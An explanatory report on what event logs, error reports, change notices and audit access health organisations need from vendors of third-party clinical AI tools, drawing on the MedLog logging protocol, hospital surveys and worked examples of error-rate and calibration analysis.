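# Logs, error reports and audit access for third-party AI tools in clinical care

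## What does a health organisation need in order to learn from an AI tool's errors?

Hospitals, clinics and health systems increasingly treat patients with the help of third-party AI tools, which are AI products that outside companies build, run or update. The vendor is the company that sells the tool and is responsible for it under the contract. Some tools estimate a patient's risk of becoming critically ill, some look for disease in scans, and some write up consultations. All of them make errors. To reduce errors, a health organisation has to find them, measure how often and for whom they occur, and explain their causes. This is called error analysis. After a correction, the organisation also has to check that the tool improved. All of this requires records of what the tool did, and the vendor often holds those records.

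AI tools are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. About 81% used some form of AI. The most common use was drafting notes automatically from recorded consultations (73%); 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 55% to help interpret medical images. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, spread very quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024, counting only tools built into the electronic health record. In 2025 the figure was 61% by the same count, and 77% with tools outside the record included. *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026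 with execs reporting increased ROI* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) covers a 2026 poll of 120 health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier. The hospital survey is a better guide to how common AI use is, because it is much larger and its results are weighted to represent the whole country.

Among hospitals with AI in 2025, 88% had tools from third-party developers and 75% had tools from their electronic health record supplier. The survey doesn't count record suppliers as third parties, but the distinction matters little to a hospital looking for evidence, because an outside company built the model either way.

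### Three kinds of tool and their errors

A deterioration score is a program that uses vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's record to compute the probability that the patient will become critically ill in the next few hours. It raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a threshold. It can raise a false alarm or fail to raise a needed one. Its probabilities can also be wrong even if it ranks patients in the right order. For example, if 40 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% deteriorate, the score is poorly calibrated, meaning that its predictions don't match how often patients deteriorate.

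An image reader marks suspected disease on an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the eye, or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's list. It can overlook a tumour, mark healthy tissue or measure a lesion wrongly. It can also get worse without any change to its software, because the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients, which is called drift. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye care, lists changes in devices, imaging protocols and population among the things to monitor once such a tool is in use.

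An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. The draft may describe an examination that never took place, give the wrong dose, or attribute the mother's diabetes to the patient. It may also omit something important, such as chest pain the patient mentioned on the way out. Errors are harder to define in a note than in a score, because two good doctors would write different notes about the same visit.

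Omissions are the hardest errors to notice with any of these tools, because an organisation that relies on complaints will hear about false alarms but not about alarms that never sounded. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of an event log, a record that the software makes each time a model runs, in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. The model, BEACON, gives early warning of circulatory and respiratory failure, and the log collected 223,840 records on 212 patients in 114 days. Clinicians had reported a burst of alarms just after admission, and the records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour. These early alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, and the team stopped sending first-hour alerts to physicians.

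The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had reported. The predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the following 8 hours. The score therefore understated the risk for patients who had not had a recent blood test.

Some errors are errors of use, where the output is right but people cause harm by how they use it. A doctor dismisses a correct alarm after a night of false ones, signs a draft note unread, or runs a child's scan through a tool meant for adults. The eye-care review holds that alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms that come too often, "undermines good tools more reliably than imperfect accuracy". This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits the Bern team's decision to cut alarms.

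How much harm an error can do also depends on how clinicians use the tool. In its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of care providers, insurers and manufacturers, rates decision support as medium impact when clinicians make the final decision. It rates diagnostic AI without a physician's review as critical. The same image-reading tool could fall in either class, so a reviewer who wants to explain an error needs to find out what the clinician saw and did as well as what the tool produced.

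### Who holds the evidence

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking her blood thinner a week ago, but the signed note lists the drug as current. Her words passed through several companies' computers before they became that note, and the mistake could have happened at any stage.

A microphone sends the conversation to the vendor, whose software turns it into a transcript. If the transcript omits the word "stopped", only the recording can prove it, and the vendor holds the recording until it deletes it. The software then combines the transcript with instructions and, in some products, facts from the patient's record to form a prompt, which the vendor also holds. An out-of-date medication list could reintroduce the drug at this step.

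The vendor often passes the prompt to an upstream provider, a company whose model or cloud service the vendor builds on, such as a large language model supplier. The provider has the best evidence of which model version ran and whether anything about it changed the week of the error. The vendor may have little more than a version label. The hospital usually has no contract with the provider, so it can't ask for this evidence directly.

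The model's text returns to the vendor, which may reformat it before a draft appears in the electronic health record. From that point, the hospital holds most of the evidence. The record system keeps the signed note, and its audit log shows who opened the chart and when. But Noori and colleagues point out that such audit logs do not capture the use of AI models. Unless somebody arranged to keep the draft, the hospital has the doctor's final text but not the tool's version, and cannot establish whether the doctor overlooked the tool's mistake or introduced a new one. If the doctor had corrected the line before signing, the case would have been a near miss (an error that somebody caught or that did no harm), and without the draft the hospital would have no record of the error.

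The hospital, or another hospital, records what happens to the patient afterwards, and the vendor doesn't see those records unless someone sends them. Only the vendor can reconstruct how the tool produced the sentence, but it can't tell from its own data whether the sentence harmed anyone. Explaining the error requires information from both the vendor and the hospital, and a way to match it to the same event.

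The hospital holds somewhat more of the relevant records for the other tools. A deterioration score draws on results that the hospital already stores, and the hospital's archive has the scan that an image reader processed. The hospital still needs the vendor's record of which version ran and when the tool fetched the data, because staff correct charts and some results arrive late.

Real supply chains can be longer than this one. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that limited visibility into AI components from subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source software complicates the response when something fails. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and image-guided neurosurgery, notes that clinicians, institutions, vendors and developers may also share responsibility, while each organisation is often left to make key decisions about validation and safety on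 its own.

### Why a model card cannot replace an event log

Vendors often answer a request for evidence with a model card, a document that describes the model before use, including its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. The card is useful, but Noori and colleagues write that model cards and the data sheets that accompany them "do not record how a model is used after deployment".

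A model card might report that a deterioration score has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that the tool raised an alarm for 85 of every 100 patients who deteriorated in the test. A doctor reviewing one patient's death cannot tell from that figure whether the alarm sounded, which blood pressure reading the tool used, or how old the reading was. The figure also may not hold at the doctor's hospital, where patients and practices differ from those in the test. An entry in the event log records the details of the case, including the tool's version, inputs and output.

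Taken together, the log entries also show how many times the tool ran, which a hospital needs to know to calculate an error rate. Ten confirmed errors in a month are 5% of 200 runs but only 0.05% of 20,000, and complaints alone do not show how many runs there were. Logs also let analysts sort the runs by conditions that no one thought to test beforehand. This is how the Bern team found the effect of ageing laboratory results, which an average over a test set could easily have hidden.

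The log records what the tool produced but not what it should have produced, so the organisation also needs a reference answer, which is the best available judgement of the correct output. For a deterioration score, this may be whether the patient deteriorated; for a scan, a second expert's reading; and for an AI scribe, a recording of the visit. Reviewers also need the model card's statement of the tool's purpose. Without it, they cannot tell whether an error came from a failure of the model or from its use on patients it was never meant for.

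### How many organisations check for themselves

Many hospitals report testing predictive models on their own patients' data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US federal data brief, gives figures for hospitals that used such models in 2024.

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
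|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| After the model went live | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals answered no. For accuracy, the share was about 3%, calculated from the reported figures. More hospitals did not know, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of health systems were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally.

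Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey and included hospitals whose models ran outside the health record. They found that 46.7% of these hospitals carried out all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models. Another 32.6% did not carry out any of the three for most of their models, and more than a quarter of this group had already adopted generative AI. Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and "evaluated" can cover anything from one look at a sample of charts to an ongoing comparison of outputs with outcomes.

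There is less evidence for scribes. In its next survey questionnaire, AHA (2025), the American Hospital Association asks hospitals what share of their generative tools they have evaluated on their own data, and for what share of their tools they have information on development, testing and use. Richwine and colleagues used that round of the survey but reported only adoption and sources, so the national figures on local evaluation still describe predictive models in 2024.

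UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a more recent survey, which the Pittsburgh health system's Center for Connected Medicine ran with KLAS Research. It found that 92% of organisations evaluated third-party tools before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated environment for testing them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 25 executives took part, so the 44% represents 11 people. Respondents' methods ranged from formal test cases with the vendor to limited pilots. UPMC also has its own testing platform to promote. The survey is at best a hint that most organisations check tools before launch but lack the means to do it well.

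### What a vendor can supply

In November 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, said it would work with the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will notice a failure and who has the authority to switch a device off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). To detect failures and explain them afterwards, a health organisation needs five things from the vendor.

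| What the vendor supplies | What it consists of | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | A record of every run, including runs that led to no alarm | What did the tool do for this patient, and how often does it do the same for others? |
| Error reports | Accounts of failures that the vendor or its other customers have found | Has this gone wrong elsewhere? |
| Notice of changes | Word of new versions, thresholds or upstream models before they take effect | Did the tool change, or did the patients? |
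| Documentation | The model card, instructions for use and known limits | What is the tool for, and how did it do in tests? |
| Audit access | The right and the technical means to inspect or test the tool and its records | Are the vendor's records and claims correct? |

Logs, error reports and audit access can seldom replace one another. If alarms double in March, the cause may be influenza, a new laboratory analyser or a new version of the model. The log will show the rise, but if its version label stays the same when an upstream provider alters the model, staff will look for the cause among the patients instead of in the software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore recommends that contracts require advance notice of changes and joint validation. Audit access would let the hospital test the new version in silent mode, on real cases but with the output hidden from clinicians,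 before anyone relies on it.

Which of the five matters most depends partly on the organisation's size. In a small hospital where twelve ward patients a year deteriorate, catching ten of them instead of nine raises a score's sensitivity from 75% to 83%. With so few cases, the hospital cannot tell from even a perfect log of them whether an update helped, so it has to rely on error reports and pooled results from the vendor's other customers.

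## What should be recorded each time the tool is used?

Medicine has no agreed format for event logs. Noori and colleagues designed one called MedLog, which they first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They modelled it on syslog, the standard protocol that general computing has used for decades to send event records from servers and network devices to one central place. Each MedLog record covers a single run, whether a clinician, a scheduled job or another model started it, and has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. If any one of these is empty, there are some errors that nobody can explain.

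### The nine fields

The header holds the record's identifier, the server's name, the time the tool fetched its data and the time the model ran. For example, a deterioration score might stay low at 10:00 despite an alarming blood test that morning. If the tool fetched its data at 09:55 and the laboratory released the result at 09:58, the model ran without that result. A reviewer without both times would probably blame the model for a delay in the data feed.

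The model field gives the model's name and version, with links to its model card. If one of the hospital's sites is still running an old version, two patients with identical readings can get different scores, and without this field nobody can explain why. The entry should also cover the software used to run the model. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a system that lets hospitals run imaging models on their own computers. They found that a model's results could change with the version of PyTorch, the software library that runs it, because some versions process images differently. They now ship each model with ten test examinations so a hospital can check that its copy gives the expected answers.

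The user field identifies at least the program that called the model and, where possible, the person who prompted the call. A score that runs only when somebody opens the chart will miss patients whose charts nobody opens, and this field would reveal that pattern. Noori and colleagues note that an individual clinician is easier to name in an outpatient clinic than on a ward, where a team shares the work.

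The target is the patient or, for office tasks, the insurance claim that the output is about. It should be recorded because software can attach a correct answer to the wrong chart. For example, a normal scan result in a cancer patient's chart looks like a missed tumour, but it may be an accurate reading of someone else's scan.

Inputs are the data the model received. For a large language model, they include the whole prompt, with the vendor's instructions. If a clinic's software sends a weight of 80 kg as 176, its value in pounds, the chart will still show the right weight and only the log will contain the wrong one. Inputs can also change in subtler ways. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitored the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions and found that a new laboratory kit had shifted the results of one blood test.

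Artifacts are what the software produces while working out its answer, such as the documents it looked up, its confidence or the factors that raised a score. If an assistant recommends an outdated dose, the list of retrieved documents may show that a withdrawn guideline was still in its database. MedLog makes this field optional. The field can also hold a language model's written reasoning, which reviewers should treat as a lead to check, since it may not reflect what determined the answer.

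Outputs are what people were supposed to see, which can differ from what the model computed. After each alarm, the software in the intensive care unit in Bern silences further alarms for a while, and for longer if the patient's risk stays high. When a patient there deteriorates without an alarm, a reviewer needs to know whether the score stayed below the threshold or the software silenced the alarm. The fix is a better model in the first case and a different silencing rule in the second.

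The outcome field should record what clinicians did and what happened to the patient. Until somebody adds the outcome, a missed deterioration looks like any other low score. If doctors act on an alarm and the patient stays stable as a result, the alarm will look false unless the field includes the treatment. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the link is between output and outcome. A doctor's statement that the alarm prompted a blood test is better evidence of a link than the fact that a test followed.

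Feedback consists of users' ratings and comments. A nurse who dismisses an alarm may think it is wrong or may already know that the patient is ill, and only she can say which. Free-text comments are hard to count, so PACS-AI asks anyone who gives a negative rating to choose a reason from a fixed list. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians gave 638 ratings in 13 weeks, 140 of them negative. The most common reasons were a missed finding (41) and disagreement with a measurement (33), while 19 concerned the wrong set of images or the wrong side of the body. Ratings covered only 14.9% of reports, and Kadoury and colleagues point out that clinicians review flagged and conflicting cases more often than others. The share of positive ratings (78.1%) therefore does not measure the models' accuracy.

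### How a record grows

Software assembles the record from successive messages because no single computer has all nine fields when the model runs. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical description of the protocol, defines five types of message. The first marks the start of a run and contains the header (which the specification calls metadata), model, user, target and inputs. Each of the other four adds an artifact, an output shown to a person, an outcome or a piece of feedback. Every message has its own identifier and time. It can also include a run identifier, which stays the same throughout the run, and the identifier of the earlier message it expands on.

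Software can write each log message once and leave it unchanged. If a hospital records an intensive care transfer as an outcome and later learns that surgeons had planned it, the hospital sends a second message with the correction. The first message stays in the log so that reviewers can see what people believed at the time.

Both linking identifiers are optional in the specification. A hospital should insist on them, because it needs at least one to match an outcome to the corresponding run of the tool.

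Here is an invented record for a deterioration score that runs every hour and raises an alarm when a patient's risk reaches 30%. Real identifiers would be longer.

| Field | Entry | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record 7f3a, run 51c8; MedLog version 1.0; server ward-app-02; fetched data at 02:09:58 and started model at 02:10:04 on 3 March 2026 | 02:10:04 |
| Model | Ward deterioration score 4.2.1, software build 318; links to model card and data sheet | 02:10:04 |
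| User | Hourly scheduled job for ward 6B; no human user | 02:10:04 |
| Target | Patient 20417 | 02:10:04 |
| Inputs | Age 71. At 02:00: heart rate 112, breathing rate 24, systolic blood pressure 98 mmHg, oxygen saturation 93%. Lactate 1.4 mmol/L, from a sample at 14:20 on 2 March | 02:10:04 |
| Artifacts | Breathing rate and blood pressure raised the score most; lactate lowered it | 02:10:05 |
| Outputs | Risk 34%, threshold 30%; alarm on the ward nurse's phone; no silencing in force | 02:10:06 |
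| Outcomes | Lactate 3.8 mmol/L at 02:40; fluids and antibiotics from 03:05; transfer to intensive care at 05:50. Link: nurse confirms that the alarm prompted the blood test | 06:30 |
| Feedback | Nurse: "Right, but late. He has looked unwell since midnight." | 07:15 |

The alarm was correct and would be listed as a success in a simple count, but the nurse's comment gives a reviewer reason to look up the runs at 00:10 and 01:10, which raised no alarm. The inputs suggest that the score was lowered by an old lactate level (a blood test that rises when organs get too little oxygen), taken almost 12 hours earlier when the patient was still well. If the log had stored the value of 1.4 without the time of the sample, the record would have looked normal.

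### Runs that fail and runs that never start

The first message goes out before the model computes anything, so a crash still leaves a record. A reviewer who sees a start message with no output can tell that something went wrong, but not what, and none of the five message types is specifically for errors.

PACS-AI handles this better. For every scan, its run history lists each model's version, start time, duration and result, and whether a person or the system started the run. If a model did not run, the history gives the reason, such as an unsupported view of the heart (a deliberate skip) or a lack of memory (a failure). In Montreal, 92 of 607 jobs failed between 6 June and 22 July 2026, all because the study contained no images of the type that the model reads. The platform rejected these jobs before the model started, so a log that begins when the model starts would miss them.

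Sometimes a failure leaves no record, not even a rejected job. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count for one of them, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, dropped to zero. Somebody had changed the text label on the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. The algorithm was working but received no scans. The team noticed because it checked the weekly counts. A hospital that relies on a vendor's log also needs its own count of the patients or scans that the tool should have processed, to compare with the number of runs.

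Cook and colleagues also separate technical failures, which produce no output, from algorithmic failures, in which the program finishes normally but its output is useless, for instance because it outlined the wrong area. Software can report technical failures automatically, but a person has to notice algorithmic ones. When an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the head and neck had a technical failure, specialists had to do the work from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

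A log can also be incomplete by design. In one MedLog pilot, on tetanus patients in Vietnam, the software created a record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%. Such a log is enough to study alarms, but not to measure how often the model missed a deterioration, because it omits runs with low scores. A hospital has the same problem if its vendor logs only alarms.

### When one answer takes many model calls

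An AI scribe may use one model to transcribe the conversation, a second to draft the note and a third to check the draft. Other tools query the same model many times. At the University of California San Diego, a tool that prepares reports on the quality of sepsis care sends a language model up to 17 questions, collects seven answers to each and takes a majority vote. In the MedLog pilot there, a typical patient had 63 records.

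Such a tool needs a separate record for each call. All the records need the same run identifier, and each must name the call that led to it. Timestamps cannot reliably show which call led to which, because calls can run in parallel on different companies' computers, whose clocks may disagree. The log should also include the text passed between steps, any documents or programs that a step used, and answers that the tool generated and then rejected. For example, if four of seven answers said that a patient had an infection and three said that he did not, someone who sees only the final "yes" cannot tell how close the vote was.

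With these links, a reviewer can look for the first step that received correct information and produced something wrong. Take the patient who stopped her blood thinner but whose note lists it as current. If the transcript contains the word "stopped" and the draft does not, the error arose in drafting. If the draft is right and the final note is wrong, the error came from the checking step, the formatting or the doctor's edit. A record with only the conversation and the final note would not show which of these steps caused the error.

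AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools, are harder to log. An agent may keep a memory of earlier cases, so the same version given the same input can behave differently in May than in April. MedLog's artifacts field can hold a snapshot of that memory. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as a single call in such a system, and they leave a demonstration to future work. Before signing a contract for an agent, a hospital should therefore ask the vendor to show it the complete log of one real task.

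### Other logs record other things

Vendors and hospitals already keep several kinds of log, and a vendor may offer one of them when a hospital asks for an event log. Denmark's national telemedicine system separates its logs in the usual way. According to eHealth Infrastructure's *Logging model*, the audit log records what happened, when, which user or service was responsible and which resource was affected, while a separate system log helps engineers solve technical problems.

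In the invented case above, a security log would show that the scoring program connected to the patient database at 02:09, which helps to detect intruders. The electronic health record's audit log might show that the nurse opened the chart at 02:14. Neither log would contain the 34%, the threshold or the old lactate value.

The audit log is still a useful supplement because it shows what people did after they saw an output. A hospital can copy these records into MedLog's outcomes field and find out, for example, how many alarms led someone to open the chart within ten minutes. The hospital should not assume that somebody read an output just because the tool produced one. PACS-AI automatically processed 413 heart examinations in about six and a half weeks, while clinicians consulted its results in roughly 50 procedures a month at first and 110 after six months.

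### What existing standards cover

Hospitals can use existing technical formats. FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health records, includes two suitable record types. AuditEvent records what a person or program did and when, and Provenance records who or what produced a piece of data and from which sources. Noori and colleagues propose using AuditEvent and other FHIR elements to connect MedLog records to patients, clinicians and measurements. They recommend basing the overall structure on PROV, a general web standard for describing the things and activities that produced data and who was responsible. None of these standards specifies which inputs, scores or thresholds an AI tool has to log, so two vendors could both use FHIR and supply very different records.

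DICOM, the standard format for medical images, can carry AI results. PACS-AI sends its findings to the hospital's image archive as reports and outlines in DICOM format, which any compatible viewer can open. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, an initiative that works out how to apply such standards in practice, has a profile called AI Results for storing and displaying such findings. These formats preserve the output and can identify the algorithm and the images it used. They were not designed to record runs that produce no result or what later happened to the patient. DICOM also has a logging service, but *Service Class Specifications* (2026) limits it to sending records of events, such as the steps of a procedure, to a central log. The service does not cover how anyone gets access to that log.

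The closest match is a draft international standard for AI logging in all industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Its log entries can include the time, source, event type, data and severity level. Software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and signs of drift can all trigger an entry. The draft also requires the developer to justify in writing which events the system logs, how accurate its clocks are and what happens when the log runs out of memory, all of which are worth asking any vendor about.

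But the draft lets developers choose which events to log according to risk, while MedLog calls for a record of every run. A vendor could plausibly satisfy the draft by logging alarms and faults in detail and routine runs hardly at all, which would leave the hospital unable to calculate an error rate.

The standard is also unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* had reached the final draft stage, and a standards catalogue still listed it as a final draft in early December. A European companion, EN 18229-1, is meant to support the EU's AI Act. The British edition of its draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May. According to VDE, a German technology association, EN 18229-1 covers the events that organisations using an AI system should monitor and what the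 instructions for use must contain. A vendor can't yet conform to a published standard on AI logging, so a contract should list the fields it requires.

MedLog defines nine fields, but its records can be stored in different ways. The Bern team kept them as rows in a table, and the San Diego team saved them in batches as files. A hospital should therefore agree on an export format as well as on the fields.

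### Keeping cost and privacy under control

Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital's MedLog records could take up gigabytes to terabytes a day, but the amount depends heavily on the tool. The Bern system recalculates its scores every five minutes, or 288 times a day per patient, from about 900 numbers derived from the patient's data. At 8 bytes per number, 30 patients would generate roughly 60 megabytes a day. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason for the vendor of a risk score to discard its inputs, although they are a real concern for tools that use scans, audio or long chains of prompts.

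One remedy is to store a reference in place of the raw data. The log entry for a scan can contain its number in the hospital's archive, which also avoids putting another copy of sensitive data in the log. References are riskier for data that people can change. If a nurse corrects a mistyped blood pressure an hour after the tool raises an alarm, a reviewer who follows a reference to the chart will find the corrected value instead of the one that caused the error. The log should store such small values directly. For larger files, it can store a reference that software computes from the file's content, so that reviewers can detect any later change.

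Another remedy is to keep a compact record of every run, and a detailed trace with artifacts and full text for only some runs. Suppose a scribe writes 20,000 notes a month and the vendor keeps detailed traces of a random 1%, or 200 notes. A fault that affects 5% of notes will appear in about ten of them. A fault that affects 0.05% of notes, or ten a month, will be missing from the sample about nine months out of ten. To catch rare faults, the system also needs triggers that save a trace when, for example, a clinician complains, the model's confidence is low or a new version has just gone live.

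Triggers alone would produce a biased sample, because they select cases that already look unusual. Noori and colleagues warn that routine cases may reveal a slow decline, or a growing habit among clinicians of accepting whatever the tool suggests. The log should therefore record why each trace was kept, and analysts should calculate error rates from the random sample only. The hospital should also set the triggers in advance. Otherwise a vendor could make its record look better by logging fewer problems.

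Many complaints arrive days after the event, when it is too late to start a detailed trace. A sensible system keeps all traces for a short period, then deletes any that are neither flagged nor in the sample. It can keep the compact records much longer. How long depends on how soon errors can be discovered. A few days may be enough for a score that predicts the next eight hours, but a tumour that an image reader missed may not be found until the next screening, years later. Any scan or document that a record refers to has to be kept as long as the record.

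Event logs contain patients' data and show how individual clinicians work. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting the logs like health records, with encryption, restricted access and a record of who has viewed them. A privacy assessment of PACS-AI under Quebec law led its developers to adopt similar rules, including fixed dates for destroying data. Clinicians may fear that managers will use the logs to judge them, so Noori and colleagues want clinicians to be well represented in the groups that govern how the logs are used.

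Vendors worry that a competitor with enough inputs, outputs and reasoning traces could imitate the model or reconstruct the vendor's prompts. This risk justifies a confidentiality agreement and limits on who can see detailed traces, but it is a weak reason to withhold the basic record from a hospital that supplied the inputs and has already seen the outputs.

### What zero-retention terms do to the log

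Some vendors use a language model from an upstream provider under zero-retention terms, so the provider agrees not to keep the prompt or the answer after replying. Hospitals have good reason to want this, because patients' words then do not remain on the provider's servers. But if a doctor discovers a week later that a note was wrong, the provider can't supply the prompt, and it exists only if the vendor or the hospital saved it at the time.

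Zero-retention terms bind the provider, but they do not normally stop the vendor from keeping its own log or sending the prompt and answer to the hospital. If a vendor cites its provider's terms to explain why it has no log, the hospital should ask what the vendor's own policy is.

The vendor should save the full prompt and answer immediately, along with the exact model version, the settings and the provider's reference number for the call. A reviewer cannot count on recreating the answer later by submitting the same prompt, because the provider may have retired that version and language models can give different answers to the same prompt. In the San Diego pilot, repeated answers did not fully agree for about one in six combinations of patient and question. Some evidence will still be lost, because the vendor can log only what the provider sends back, which may not include text the provider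 filtered out or the model's reasoning before it answered.

If a vendor promises the hospital that it will not retain any data, it has to send the hospital the complete record and wait for confirmation that it arrived before deleting its own copy.

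## How does a health organisation find and explain errors from these records?

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for finding an AI tool's errors, adapted from a procedure for auditing AI inside companies. The auditor writes down what the tool is for and what harm it could do, maps the steps of care around it, collects the relevant data and documents, tests for errors, and decides what to change. Both users and developers can carry out the audit. A hospital can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can control which patients the tool is used on and what staff do with the output. According to Cook and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic's radiology team now collects data on failures as part of a continuing audit of this kind.

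### Deciding what counts as an error

Liu and colleagues count any inaccurate output as an error, along with any correct output that the tool reached for a bad reason. For example, a model may identify skin cancers from the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles, and it will probably fail on an unmarked mole. When errors recur under particular conditions, Liu and colleagues call this a failure mode.

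These definitions are too general to apply to a chart. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) leaves it to each trial's investigators to define what counts as an error, which can range from a small loss of accuracy to no output at all. A hospital has to do the same. For a deterioration score, it might count an alarm as correct if the alarm came before the ward team called for help and the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours of the alarm.

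The hospital also has to choose whether to count alarms or hospital stays. A score that runs every hour can raise twelve alarms for one patient, so counting alarms gives more weight to patients who are ill for a long time. Counting stays avoids this. Repeated records from the same patient also affect estimates of uncertainty, because they resemble each other. The 223,840 records from the intensive care unit in Bern came from only 212 admissions, so Noori and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients. Treating every record as independent would have made their results look far more precise than they were.

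The hospital should settle this before anyone sees the results. Noori and colleagues warn that people judged on a measure may improve the measure without improving care.

### Getting reference answers and drawing a sample

Some reference answers, such as a transfer to intensive care, are already in the hospital's records. Others come from normal work. At the Mayo Clinic, some algorithms draw outlines around organs, and specialists correct these outlines before anyone uses them. For three of these algorithms, the team keeps the corrected outlines and compares them with the originals to see where the software went wrong.

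If nobody routinely establishes the right answer, experts have to review cases. They should not see the tool's output first, because it may influence them, and they should judge each case on what staff could have known at the time. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) studied errors in the decisions that clinical AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis. Its review form showed the evidence available at the time of each decision, and let reviewers write their own correction before they read one drafted by a model. Where expert review is impossible, Liu and colleagues suggest weaker sources, such as incident registers and user feedback, as long as analysts state the limitations of those sources.

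The sample must include cases the tool did not flag, because reviewers cannot count the patients it missed from its alarms alone. They should draw the sample from the hospital's own list of admissions, which also includes patients for whom the tool never ran.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that scores patients' risk of deterioration during 10,000 stays, and the patient becomes critically ill in 500 of them. The tool flags 1,000 stays, and 200 of these flags are correct. That leaves 800 false alarms, 300 missed cases and 8,700 stays correctly left unflagged.

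| | Became critically ill | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 200 / 1,000 = 20%, so four out of five alarms that a nurse answers will be false. The sensitivity, the share of critically ill patients whom the tool flagged, is 200 / 500 = 40%. The specificity, the share of the other patients whom the tool correctly did not flag, is 8,700 / 9,500, or about 91.6%.

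Accuracy is a poor measure when most patients do not have the condition. A vendor could also report that the tool was right in 8,900 of 10,000 stays, an accuracy of 89%, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be right in 9,500 stays, or 95%, without helping any patients.

The positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If only 250 of the 10,000 patients became critically ill, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 100 correct flags and about 821 false ones, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 11%.

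The table applies only if the hospital knows the outcome of every stay. If experts have to read the charts, they might review all 1,000 flagged stays and a random 300 of the 9,000 others. They would expect to find about 10 missed patients in that sample. Each sampled stay represents 30 stays, so the estimate is 300 missed patients in all. The sample could contain more or fewer by chance. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this, runs from about 160 to 540 missed patients, so the sensitivity could be between 27% and 55%. With 1,200 sampled charts and 40 missed patients, the range for sensitivity narrows to between 33% and 48%.

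Finding no errors also leaves some uncertainty. If a tool makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). A hospital that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For a tool that runs 20,000 times a month, that could still mean almost 200 errors a month. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

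### Checking the probabilities

The figures in the table apply to a single alarm threshold. To judge the score across all thresholds, analysts often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the score ranks every such pair correctly.

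To check a score's calibration, analysts group the runs by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its patients who became ill. For example, if the average prediction for the 1,000 flagged stays was 35%, the tool overstated their risk, because only 20% became critically ill. Analysts cannot detect this kind of fault from the AUROC, which depends only on how the predictions are ranked. Halving every prediction would leave the AUROC unchanged but would change which patients cross a fixed alarm threshold.

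A model's calibration often gets worse before its ranking of patients does. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes earlier research by Davis and colleagues in which models of acute kidney injury kept ranking patients well while their probabilities became steadily less accurate. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after launch, found that loss of calibration was a consistent early sign of failure. It recommends checking calibration regularly, even if outcomes are available for only some patients or arrive late.

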